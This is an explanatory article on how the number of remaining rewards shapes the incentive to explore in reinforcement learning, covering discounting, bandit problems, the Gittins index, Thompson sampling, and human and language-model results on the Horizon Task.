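# How the Number of Future Rewards Changes the Incentive to Explore in Reinforcement Learning

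## What exploration is, and how episodes and horizons are defined

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The system rarely knows its surroundings in advance, so it must choose between exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration, which is taking some other action partly for the information it yields. A diner who has found one good restaurant in an unfamiliar city faces a similar choice. If this is the diner's last night in town, the good restaurant is the sensible choice. If the diner is staying for six months, it makes sense to try other places first, since the diner can return to anything better on the remaining evenings. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard,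 2013) uses a similar example and explains that a one-time visitor is cautious about unfamiliar dishes because, even if one turns out well, there will be no later meal at which to order it again.

Information is worth what its later uses are worth, so a diner on a short stay should behave differently from one on a long stay, even if they have the same tastes and curiosity. The value of information is less obvious for a learning machine, because the number of later uses depends on how its designers have defined its objective, and the usual terms conflate several definitions.

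### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state (the agent's position in a maze, say), the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with less weight on the later ones. The discount factor, written γ, sets those weights: it is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. If an agent's next three rewards are 2, 0 and 10, its return is

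- with γ = 1: 2 + 0 + 10 = 12
- with γ = 0.9: 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1
- with γ = 0.5: 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5

Changing γ can reverse an agent's best decision even when the agent knows everything about its environment. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork with an immediate reward of 10 on the left and a reward of 200 four steps later on the right. At γ = 0.4 the later reward is worth only 5.12, so the agent should go left, but at γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5 and the agent should go right.

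The horizon is the number of future steps or episodes whose rewards count in the objective. Discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero, so a discounted objective is described by its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all the weight. For a discount factor γ, this is usually approximated as 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. But covering 95% of the weight takes about three times as many steps. When Samiei and colleagues had agents gather rewards on a grid, the best setting corresponded to about 16 steps if the rewards were tightly clustered and about 32 if they were widely dispersed.

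### What a test is worth

A rough rule connects the horizon with exploration. Let *c* be the reward that an agent expects to give up now by testing something unfamiliar, *N* the number of later occasions on which it could use the result, *p* the probability that the result changes its choice, and *g* the average gain on each later occasion if it does. The test is worth making if

*c* < *N* × *p* × *g*.

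Suppose restaurant quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the diner's favorite scores 0.8. A new place scores 0.5 on average, so trying one lowers tonight's expected score by 0.3. It has a 0.2 probability of beating the favorite, and when it does, its average score is 0.9, a gain of 0.1. Each later night therefore adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected benefit, so the benefit equals the loss when there are 15 later nights. On the last night, *N* is zero, so there is no later benefit to offset the loss. With 180 nights left, *N* is 179 and the expected benefit is about 3.6, twelve times the loss.

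The physicist Richard Feynman solved this problem in the late 1970s but left only cryptic notes. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered them and proved the solution optimal in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. With *n* nights left, including tonight, the diner should keep trying new restaurants until one scores above √*n*/(√*n* + 1), then return to it every night. The threshold is 0.5 on the last night, 0.8 with 16 nights left and about 0.93 with 180.

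The rough rule gives exactly these thresholds. If the best restaurant so far scores *b*, the rule becomes *b* − ½ < (*n* − 1)(1 − *b*)²/2, and the two sides are equal at Feynman's value. The rule is exact because the threshold falls as the nights pass. A diner who is barely willing to experiment tonight will have stopped by tomorrow, so the only later uses of tonight's result are the repeat visits that *N* counts. People come fairly close to these thresholds without doing any algebra. Christian and colleagues gave the problem to 2,520 participants, with stays of 7, 14 or 28 nights, and found that their standards fell as the stay ran out. They fell in a straight line instead of following Feynman's curve, but the participants' results were only slightly worse for it.

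Feynman's diner learns a restaurant's exact quality in one visit. When outcomes are noisy, one test may be inconclusive, and its main benefit may be to show whether a second is worthwhile. Calculating the exact value of information then requires considering every sequence of results that might follow. Discounting also changes what *N* means. If the later occasions go on forever, one per step, their weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Even a diner who will never leave town should stick with the restaurant that scores 0.8 when discounting at 0.9 a night, because 9 × 0.02 is less than 0.3. At 0.99, the same diner should keep trying new restaurants.

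### Three meanings of "episodic"

An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite end, after which the environment returns to a starting state. A continuing task never divides into episodes. People who call a task episodic may mean that the return stops at the episode's end, that the environment resets, or that the agent loses its memory, and all three often happen together. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes the typical use of language models in these terms: a user asks, the model answers, little or nothing carries over to the next exchange, and the model aims only at outcomes within the current one.

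A small maze with one junction and two rooms, each behind a one-way door, can show how these concepts differ. The agent knows that the left room gives a reward of 6 per round. The right room gives either 10 per round, with probability ¼, or nothing, with probability ¾, and its reward stays the same for all ten rounds.

The arrangement that favors exploration most lets the agent return to the junction after each round, remember what it has seen, and count the reward of all ten rounds. Always going left earns 60. Going right first earns an average of 2.5 in that round, and the agent can then spend the other nine rounds in whichever room is better, at an average of 7 a round, for a total of 65.5. Under the rule, the test gives up 3.5 in reward and gains 9 × ¼ × 4 = 9.

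If the return instead stops at the end of each round and nothing else changes, the right door is worth 2.5 and the left door 6 in every round, so an agent that maximizes this return never opens the right door. The agent would remember what it found there and could use that knowledge in the nine rounds that follow, but the return it maximizes doesn't include rewards from those rounds.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the return and the reset can be chosen separately. Their agents moved about a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, lost 1 for each move, and restarted from a random cell after three steps. One agent was given the time remaining and counted only the rewards within the three steps. It learned to head for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stand still. Another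 had the same three-step episodes, but its learning algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption and added an estimate of what the agent could still have earned from its last position. That agent learned to head for the reward of 50. The layout never changed and both agents trained until their behavior settled, so the difference comes from their objectives rather than from what either had discovered.

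The next case still counts the rewards from all ten rounds and lets the agent keep its memory, but the agent no longer returns to the junction. Its first choice of door now fixes the room for every round, and the left room is worth 60 while the right is worth 25 on average. Exploring the right room is no longer worthwhile, even though the horizon is just as long, because the agent cannot switch rooms if the right one turns out to be worse. A reset lets the agent reverse a mistake, which can matter as much as the number of future rewards.

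Resets also help agents that could in principle find their own way back. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots in unbroken runs of three million steps, then repeated the training with a small chance at each step (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000) of returning the robot to a starting position. Rewards after a reset still counted. Overall, training with resets produced significantly better policies. Resets may help both agents that explore too little and agents that wander too far. A humanoid robot that had to stand up had spent long periods stuck near the floor, and the resets got it out. Without resets, a swimming robot's joint angle drifted into increasingly unusual values. Resets kept the robot in a smaller region where it could learn something useful.

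The same researchers also ran tasks in which a fall or a lost game triggers a reset. When the return included rewards after the reset, the policies took higher-reward actions and incurred more resets than policies from the ordinary episodic version, in which the return stops at the reset.

The benefit of exploring also depends on memory. Suppose the maze again resets between rounds and all ten rounds count, but the agent's memory is erased after each one. Going right still lowers the expected reward by 3.5, and it now has no later benefit because the agent starts the next round knowing no more than before. It should therefore go left every time. A chalk mark on the door would preserve the discovery, as long as the reset didn't erase it. If the reset rearranged the rooms at random, exploring would be just as useless even with memory intact, because the agent would remember a maze that no longer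 existed.

### The policy and the algorithm that trains it

In ordinary training, the return includes only rewards from the current episode, and the policy keeps no memory of earlier episodes. The agent still usually does better in its thousandth episode than in its first, because the learning algorithm updates the policy after seeing the results.

The policy and the algorithm have different horizons. Suppose training in the maze lasts 10,000 rounds and the policy's score covers one round at a time. Within a round, nothing the agent learns behind the right door can raise that score, so *N* is zero. Over the whole training run, the algorithm can use what it learns from a visit in the first round in 9,999 later rounds. The visit lowers the reward by 3.5 once, and one time in four it allows the algorithm to produce a policy that earns 4 more in every later round. A policy that is optimal for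 its own objective may therefore do a poor job of collecting data for its own training.

Most common algorithms do not calculate what a visit of this kind is worth. They estimate each action's return from the results so far, and the estimate has no term for what another trial would reveal. Increasing γ gives more weight to later rewards but does not add such a term, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can still settle on the left door and never learn what is behind the other.

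Designers therefore add exploration from outside. The default method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Even Samiei and colleagues, whose method adapts the horizon to the task, start each new task with ε at 1, so that every action is random, and gradually lower it to 0.05. In the maze, an agent with ε = 0.1 that currently prefers the left door opens the right one in about one round out of twenty. The chance that it tries the right door at least once is 40% within ten rounds and more than 99% within a hundred. However much it has learned, it also keeps choosing the worse door at that same rate, which is a good reason to lower ε over time.

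Random choice is easy to program and works tolerably when discoveries lie one step away, but it does badly when they lie several steps away. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance of making five particular moves in a row, all against the current estimates, is about one in a hundred million. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, class random choice as undirected exploration, since it ignores what the agent has and has not yet seen, and point out that it may repeat unsafe actions on a real robot. Directed methods use the agent's experience, and many add a bonus to the reward for actions whose value is still uncertain. A bonus of 4 for entering an untried room would make the right door worth 6.5 on the first visit, against 6 for the left, and the agent would open it even though its return counts only rewards from the current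 round. Intrinsic rewards such as a novelty bonus work this way. They reward the agent immediately for gathering information, so the information no longer has to be useful later within the policy's horizon.

The other remedy is to lengthen that horizon. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, and let that activity persist across several episodes in the same environment. The activity adapts to the present environment within a few episodes, while a conventional algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over many environments. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weights as changing only once every *K* episodes, and attributes the need to explore to the objective, the total reward over all *K*. If *K* = 10 and the right room is rich in a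 quarter of the training mazes, the network would earn the most by opening the right door first, even without a bonus for exploring.

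## Choosing between a known and an unknown slot machine

Unlike a meal in Feynman's problem, one play of a slot machine reveals little about how good it is, because good and bad machines alike can pay or fail to pay on any given play. Suppose a gambler can choose between two machines that each pay either 1 or nothing. The known machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 on every play. The unknown machine pays 1 with a fixed probability *p*, and the gambler starts out thinking every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior and problems of this kind bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine.

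The gambler's beliefs about the unknown machine depend only on its number of payouts, *s*, and failures, *f*. By Bayes' rule, its probability of paying on the next play is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one payout and 1/3 after one failure. On any single play, the untested machine is therefore a worse bet than the known one, with a 0.5 chance of paying instead of 0.6.

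### Working backward from the last play

Backward induction solves the problem by starting at the last play, when there are no later rewards to consider, and working back one play at a time. At each stage, the gambler already knows the expected total reward from playing optimally afterward.

Playing the known machine reveals nothing new, so the gambler never gains by postponing a test of the unknown one. A gambler who plans to play the known machine first and the unknown one later could swap the order, collect the same average payouts and have the information sooner. At each stage, the gambler therefore only needs to compare trying the unknown machine now with playing the known machine until the end.

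With one play left, the gambler picks the machine that is more likely to pay out. At the start, this is the known machine, with a probability of 0.6, but one payout from the unknown machine raises its estimated probability to 2/3, so it becomes the better choice.

**With two plays left**, trying the unknown machine earns 1/2 on average at once. If it pays, the gambler stays for an expected 2/3, and if it fails, the gambler moves to the known machine for 0.6:

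1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.133.

Two plays of the known machine are worth 1.2, so the gambler should not explore.

**With three plays left**, a payout on the first leaves two plays and an estimate of 2/3. Staying is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367, because a second payout raises the estimate to 3/4 and a failure sends the gambler back to the known machine. If the first play fails, the known machine is worth 1.2 over the last two plays and another try of the unknown one only 0.933. Exploring is worth

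1/2 + 1/2 × 1.367 + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783,

which is just short of the known machine's 1.8.

**With four plays left**, the gambler needs the value of having three plays left after a payout. A second payout lifts the estimate to 3/4 with two plays to go, and staying is then worth 3/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/2, and the known machine's 1.2 is the better choice. The three plays are therefore worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. If the first play fails, the gambler takes 1.8 from the known machine. Exploring is worth

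1/2 + 1/2 × 2.067 + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433,

and four plays of the known machine are worth 2.4. Exploring begins to pay at four plays. With five, the margin grows to 3.087 against 3.

By the rough rule from the restaurant example, testing the unknown machine and staying with the known one are equally good here. Testing gives up 0.1 on average, and half the time it leads the gambler to a machine that is better by 0.067 on average, so the benefit over three later plays is 3 × 1/2 × 0.067 = 0.1. The exact value of testing is higher because a gambler who stays with the unknown machine after a payout can still switch back later. One time in six, the first play pays out and the second fails. Switching back then adds an average of 0.1 on each of the last two plays, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.433 and 2.4 (1/6 × 0.2 = 0.033).

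The calculation uses only expected payouts, so the gambler needs no taste for novelty to try the unknown machine. The result of a test matters only because the gambler can act on it. If the gambler had to fix all four choices in advance, the unknown machine would be worth 0.5 on every play and there would be no reason to try it. With three plays left, the machine is just as unfamiliar, but the gambler should not try it. A taste for novelty that added 0.1 to the value of the first try would lead the gambler to try the machine with only two plays left, at an average loss of 0.067 in payouts.

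The same calculation shows how high the known machine's chance of paying out must be to make exploring pointless. This break-even probability is 0.5 with one play left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives 0.811 with 40 plays left and 0.856 with 80.

### A game that ends at random

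Now suppose the game has no fixed last play but ends after each play with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the gambler has done. A gambler who wants the largest expected total reward should then play the same way as one who plays forever and discounts rewards by a factor of γ per play.

To prove this, number the plays from 0. Play *t* takes place only if the game has survived *t* chances to end, which has probability γᵗ. Take any strategy and let *R*ₜ be its average payout on play *t*, given that the play takes place. The strategy's expected total is

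*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …,

which is also its discounted return in a game that never ends. The averages *R*ₜ are the same in both games because the ending has nothing to do with the machines, so the game's survival reveals nothing about *p*. Since the two totals agree for every strategy, the same strategy is best in both. Setting every payout to 1 gives the expected number of plays, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the usual figure for the effective horizon.

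*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the whole experiment stops at each step. Discounting and random stopping are equivalent only in their average total reward. With γ = 0.9, about half of all games end within seven plays, so a gambler who worried about short games might want a different strategy.

If a game has the same probability of ending after each play, the expected number of remaining plays is the same after fifty plays as it was at the start. Only new evidence can therefore change the gambler's choice. Similarly, a diner who might be called home with the same probability each night should keep the same standard throughout, unlike Feynman's diner.

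### The Gittins index

With several unknown machines, backward induction soon becomes impractical because the gambler has to consider every combination of their results. For years, many researchers thought the problem was hopeless. According to the mathematician Peter Whittle, a well-known colleague was asked how he would react to news of a solution and replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

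John Gittins and David Jones had solved the discounted version in *A Dynamic Allocation Index for the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1974). Their method gives each machine a single number, now known as the Gittins index. If the only alternative to an unknown machine is one that pays a fixed amount λ on every play, the index is the value of λ at which the gambler is indifferent between the two for the next play. This is the same break-even payout as in the four-play game, but calculated for an endless game with discounted rewards.

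An equivalent definition uses stopping rules, which tell the gambler when to quit on the basis of results so far. If τ is the number of plays before quitting (at least one) and *r*ₜ the reward on play *t*, the index is

*G* = the maximum, over all stopping rules, of E[sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ for *t* < τ] / E[sum of γᵗ for *t* < τ].

This is the highest reward per discounted play that any stopping rule can achieve. For the machine with the uniform prior and γ = 0.9, quitting after one play gives 0.5. Quitting at the first failure gives 0.677, because a good machine then gets more plays than a bad one. The best rule gives 0.703 and differs in that the gambler keeps playing after the first failure if at least two payouts came before it.

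| γ | Expected number of plays | Index with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.559 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.621 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.703 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.761 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.870 |

The values for γ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 follow from Katehakis and Derman's tables, the value for 0.99 comes from Villar and colleagues, and the value for 0.95 comes from solving the indifference equation numerically. If the known machine pays with probability 0.6, a gambler with γ = 0.5 should ignore the unknown machine, but a gambler with γ = 0.75 should try it. The indices for these two gamblers are close to the break-even values for fixed games of two and four plays, which are 0.556 and 0.616.

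The index theorem states that always playing the machine with the highest index maximizes the expected discounted reward, however many machines there are. It requires that

- the gambler plays one machine at a time;
- a machine stays exactly as it was while the gambler plays another, and pays nothing;
- the machines are independent, so that results on one reveal nothing about the others;
- the game never ends, and the same γ applies at every step.

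Ten machines, each with 100 possible states, have 100¹⁰ joint states, but the gambler can calculate each machine's index separately, using only that machine's 100 states. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, attribute this simplicity to no decision being irrevocable. A machine the gambler passes over now will be in the same condition later.

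Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives a short proof. Suppose a casino charges a fee for each play and starts each machine's fee at the most a gambler would pay per play if free to quit at any time. This fee equals the machine's index. When results become so poor that the gambler would rather quit, the casino lowers the fee just enough to make another play worthwhile. Fees therefore never rise, and under any strategy the gambler's expected reward is at most the expected fees.

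The last step is to find the strategy that pays the most in fees. Each machine has its own sequence of fees, which never rise and don't depend on when the gambler plays the machine. Since later payments count for less, the discounted total is largest when the highest fees come first. If one machine's fees run 10, 10, 9, 5 and another's run 20, 15, 7, 4, the best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4. A gambler who always plays the machine with the highest index pays the fees in this order. This gambler also breaks even exactly, because they never leave a machine before its fee has dropped. Their reward therefore equals the most that any strategy could pay in fees, so no strategy can earn more.

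The gap between a machine's index and its expected payout measures how much its unfamiliarity is worth. At γ = 0.99, this gap is 0.37 for the untested machine, and it narrows as results accumulate. Suppose one machine has paid once in three plays and another five times in ten. With a uniform prior for both, their expected payouts are 0.4 and 0.5, but their indices are 0.673 and 0.650. The gambler should play the first machine despite its lower expected payout, because there is more left to learn about it.

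### Settling on the worse machine for good

Optimal exploration can still end with the wrong choice. When γ = 0.9, the unknown machine's index is 0.703, so the gambler tries it instead of the known machine that pays with probability 0.6. If it doesn't pay, its estimated probability of paying drops to 1/3, and another try would give up 0.267 in expected reward.

No information could be worth that much. Even if one more play revealed *p* exactly, it would help only if *p* exceeded 0.6. Counting the gain as zero otherwise, the average gain on each later play would be 0.4³/3, or about 0.021. The later plays have a total weight of 9, so the benefit is at most 0.192. The gambler should therefore return to the known machine. Playing it reveals nothing about the unknown machine, so the comparison stays the same on every later play and the gambler never switches back.

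At the start, the unknown machine has a 40% chance of being the better one. The chance that it is better and also fails on its first play is 8%. So in one of every five games in which the unknown machine is better, it fails on its first play and an optimal gambler never plays it again.

A longer effective horizon reduces this risk. At γ = 0.99, the index after one failure is 0.70, so the gambler tries again, but after two failures it is 0.567 and the gambler quits. The chance that the machine is better and fails twice at the start is about 2%. No discount factor below 1 removes the risk. Each failure makes it less likely that the machine is better, while the total weight of the future stays fixed at γ/(1 − γ). After enough failures in a row, the expected future gain from another test is smaller than the expected immediate loss, and any machine that sometimes fails can produce such a run.

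*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who must choose between two prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the less profitable price, which economists call incomplete learning. Two sellers with the same prior beliefs and identical markets can end up charging different prices forever because their first few customers behaved differently. Easley and Kiefer (1988) and Aghion and colleagues (1991) extended the analysis to much wider ranges of possible actions.

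A gambler who maximizes discounted reward can reason correctly and still settle on the worse machine. To be sure of finding the better one, the gambler would have to keep making tests that lose more reward on average than they gain. Rules designed for low regret over a very long run do keep testing every machine, but they aren't designed to maximize discounted reward.

### Where the index fails

The most common exception to the theorem is a game with a fixed number of plays. In such a game, an idle machine does not stay the same, because the number of plays left falls while the gambler plays another machine. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, considers the undiscounted total reward over a fixed horizon the most relevant objective in many applications.

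A natural fix is to recalculate the index at each step, allowing only stopping rules that end within the remaining plays. This captures the decline in exploration well. With 80 plays left, the index is still higher for the machine that has paid out once in three plays (0.655) than for the one that has paid out five times in ten (0.638). With 40 left, the second machine is slightly ahead, at 0.6075 to 0.6067. On the last play, the index equals the expected payout, which is 0.4 for the first machine and 0.5 for the second.

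But the repaired rule is not always optimal. Suppose machine A pays 15 on its third play and nothing otherwise, machine B pays 6 on its first play and nothing afterward, and the gambler has three plays. A's best average is 5 per play and B's is 6, so the rule picks B. Only two plays then remain, too few to reach A's prize, so the gambler finishes with 6 instead of 15. In an endless discounted game, playing B first would be right, because it would only delay the larger prize. Such losses are often small in practice. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) proves that the repaired rule has near-optimal regret when rewards and prior beliefs follow normal distributions.

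The theorem also fails if the machines change while idle. If the unknown machine's probability drifts, old failures become less relevant, and a gambler who gave up on the machine may have reason to try it again. Whittle proposed an index for these "restless" problems in 1988. The index does not exist for every such problem, and following it may not be optimal even when it does, though Villar and colleagues report that it is usually close to optimal.

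A different problem arises when playing one machine gives information about others. Imagine a third machine that never pays, but playing it reveals which of the other two is better. Its index is zero because the index counts only the machine's own rewards, yet it could be well worth playing once. An important case is searching for the best settings of a system when similar settings give similar results. For this case, *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) recommends the index as a design principle that often works well but isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

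### Thompson sampling

Many practical methods skip the calculation of future value. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the gambler plays each machine with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. An easy way to do this is to draw a random value of *p* for each machine from the gambler's current beliefs about it, then play the machine with the highest value.

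The uniform prior gives the unknown machine a 40% chance of beating 0.6, so Thompson sampling tries it first 40% of the time, whether the gambler has one play left or a thousand. With one play left, this lowers the expected reward by 0.04, and the gambler has no later play in which to use the result. With a thousand left, the gambler should try the machine immediately. After one failure, the chance of trying it again falls to 16%, but it never reaches zero, so a few unlucky plays don't rule out a machine for good. Thompson sampling is therefore a heuristic that accounts for uncertainty about the machines but not for the horizon, which determines how much the gambler can use what they learn.

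Villar and colleagues compared several rules in simulated clinical trials with 148 patients and two treatments, with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Their version of Thompson sampling starts with equal allocation and relies more on the evidence as the trial proceeds, so its allocations depend partly on the trial's length.

| Allocation rule | Average successes | Chance of detecting the better treatment |
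|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 80% |
| Treatment that currently looks best | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 36% |
| Index recalculated for the patients remaining | 70.7 | 28% |

Giving everyone the better treatment from the start would have produced 74 successes. The index rules come closest, but they assign so few patients to the worse treatment (16 to 19 on average) that the trial often ends without statistical proof of which is better. The recalculated index assigns so few because its horizon covers only the 148 people in the trial, which leaves out any benefit their results could have for later patients.

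## People and language models with one or six choices left

When people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, they mostly play the one they prefer, so they soon know more about it. When they switch, an observer can't easily tell whether they wanted information or had changed their minds about which machine pays more. The psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task (2014) to separate these explanations by controlling what players know before their first free choice and varying how many choices they have left.

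### How the Horizon Task works

Participants play many short games, each with a new pair of slot machines. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, describe the steps of a game:

1. The computer sets one machine's average payout at 40 or 60 points and makes the other's 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. Single payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8.
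2. The participant makes four forced plays on machines that the computer picks. In equal-information games they play each machine twice. In unequal-information games they play one machine once and the other three times.
3. The participant then makes either one free choice or six, and knows in advance which it will be.

The main analysis uses only the first free choice. At that point, participants in short and long games have received the same amount of information about the same kinds of machines. The games differ only in whether participants have zero or five more choices in which to use what they learn. Including later choices would confound the comparison, because a participant who tried the less familiar machine first would know more by the second choice than one who didn't.

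Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring in this task. In directed exploration, a person favors the machine that would tell them more, which here is the one they have played only once. In random exploration, their choices become noisier, so they sometimes pick the machine that looks worse. The standard model combines the two in a formula for the probability of choosing machine A over machine B:

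P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(Δ*R* + *α*Δ*I* + *b*)/*η*]).

Δ*R* is A's average payout in the forced plays minus B's. Δ*I* is 1 if the participant has played A less often than B, −1 if more often, and 0 if equally often. The information bonus *α* measures directed exploration in points, *η* measures decision noise, and *b* measures any preference for the left or right side.

Suppose machine A gave 50 points on its only forced play, machine B averaged 55 over three, and the participant has no side preference. With no bonus and noise *η* = 5, they choose A 27% of the time. A bonus of 8 points raises this to 65%. Doubling the noise without a bonus raises it to 38%, and more noise can't raise it above 50%. In equal-information games, Δ*I* is zero, so the bonus has no effect and only noise can make the participant choose the machine with the lower average more often.

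According to Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, the best strategy in equal-information games is always to choose the machine with the higher average. A Bayes-optimal player would therefore never add noise, however long the game. But noise is a substitute for calculating the value of information, and it requires less computation.

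### People explore more with six choices left

Luo and colleagues pooled earlier Horizon Task experiments with 1,392 participants and about 1.27 million plays. Participants had a larger information bonus and more decision noise with six choices left than with one. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports a similar pattern in a game with three options. In longer games, participants chose the high-value option less often and the novel and low-value options more often.

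Directed and random exploration seem to depend on different processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, which reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links only directed exploration to how steeply people discount future rewards, which fits the effect of discounting in the two-machine problem.

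These effects describe people on average and are much less reliable for individuals. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart. Consistency between sessions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for the horizon's effect on a participant's information bonus and 0.11 for its effect on how closely their choices followed the average payouts. In the second session, the second effect disappeared for the group as a whole, while directed exploration still increased with the horizon.

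### How random is random exploration?

The noise term *η* covers everything the formula fails to predict, including the effects of any complicated rule people might follow in long games. Luo and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of neural network, which can learn far more complicated rules, to predict the first free choice. If the extra noise in long games came from a hidden rule, the networks should have improved predictions most in those games and narrowed the gap with short games.

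| Method of prediction | Accuracy with one choice left | Accuracy with six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, all participants pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks, all participants pooled | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Neural networks given each participant's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Neural networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Neural networks with memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

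The networks given each participant's identity assigned more accurate probabilities to the choices than the formula did. On a scale where zero means no better than knowing how often people choose the right-hand machine, the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39, and the formula scored 0.22. But the gap between short and long games remained about 6 percentage points, the same as when the researchers fitted the formula separately to each participant. The gap also appeared in participants' first games, so it can't be due only to habits they picked up during the experiment.

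Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained. This would be expected if people explore less when they have fewer chances to use the results. But it is weaker evidence than the first free choice provides, because participants also know more about the machines by the end, and their choices are easier to predict when they clearly favor one machine.

The title *Random Exploration is Random* is stronger than these results support. The results make it unlikely that the extra noise is merely a side effect of an overly simple formula, but they don't prove that the brain uses true randomness, because a network can only find patterns in the data it receives. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and list things they didn't measure, such as eye movements, fidgeting, attention and boredom. Any of these could determine a choice that looks random in the data.

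To measure randomness more directly, Wang and Wilson secretly gave 65 participants each game twice, several minutes apart, with identical forced plays and payouts. A participant following a fixed rule based on what was on the screen would make the same choice both times. If the choices were independent and a participant picked the lower-average machine with probability *p*, the two choices would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 42% for *p* = 0.3. Participants changed their choices more often in long games than in short ones, but less often than independent choices would imply. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability came from the machines' displayed results, which leaves at most 86% for true randomness. Some of the remainder could have causes unrelated to the game, such as a passing mood.

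### Language models on the Horizon Task

A text version of the task tells a language model what each machine has paid so far and how many rounds remain, then asks it to choose. The model gets no further training, so it has to learn from the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* and found no sign that the number of choices left affected its information bonus or its noise. GPT-3 also tended to pick whichever machine it had seen more often, even without a good reason. Binz and Schulz suggest that this tendency came partly from its training to predict text, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

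GPT-3 still lost fewer points than people, with an average regret of 2.72 per choice compared with 3.24. In *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, six of seven well-known models also beat the human score on the Horizon Task, and most of them barely explored.

Players can score well without exploring because they already learn a lot about the machines from the forced plays. If the five payout gaps listed above are equally common, a player who picks the machine with the higher average so far on the first free choice loses only about 0.7 points in equal-information games and 0.9 in unequal ones, compared with a player who knows which machine is better. Researchers can therefore learn little from the score about whether a player responds to the horizon, and need to compare first choices directly.

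Both tests also set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Any noise in its answers must then be a fixed response to the prompt, like the part of human variability that Wang and Wilson traced to the displayed results. One model in *CogBench*, LLaMA-2-70-chat, still scored higher than people on random exploration, so a high noise score doesn't show that a model chooses at random.

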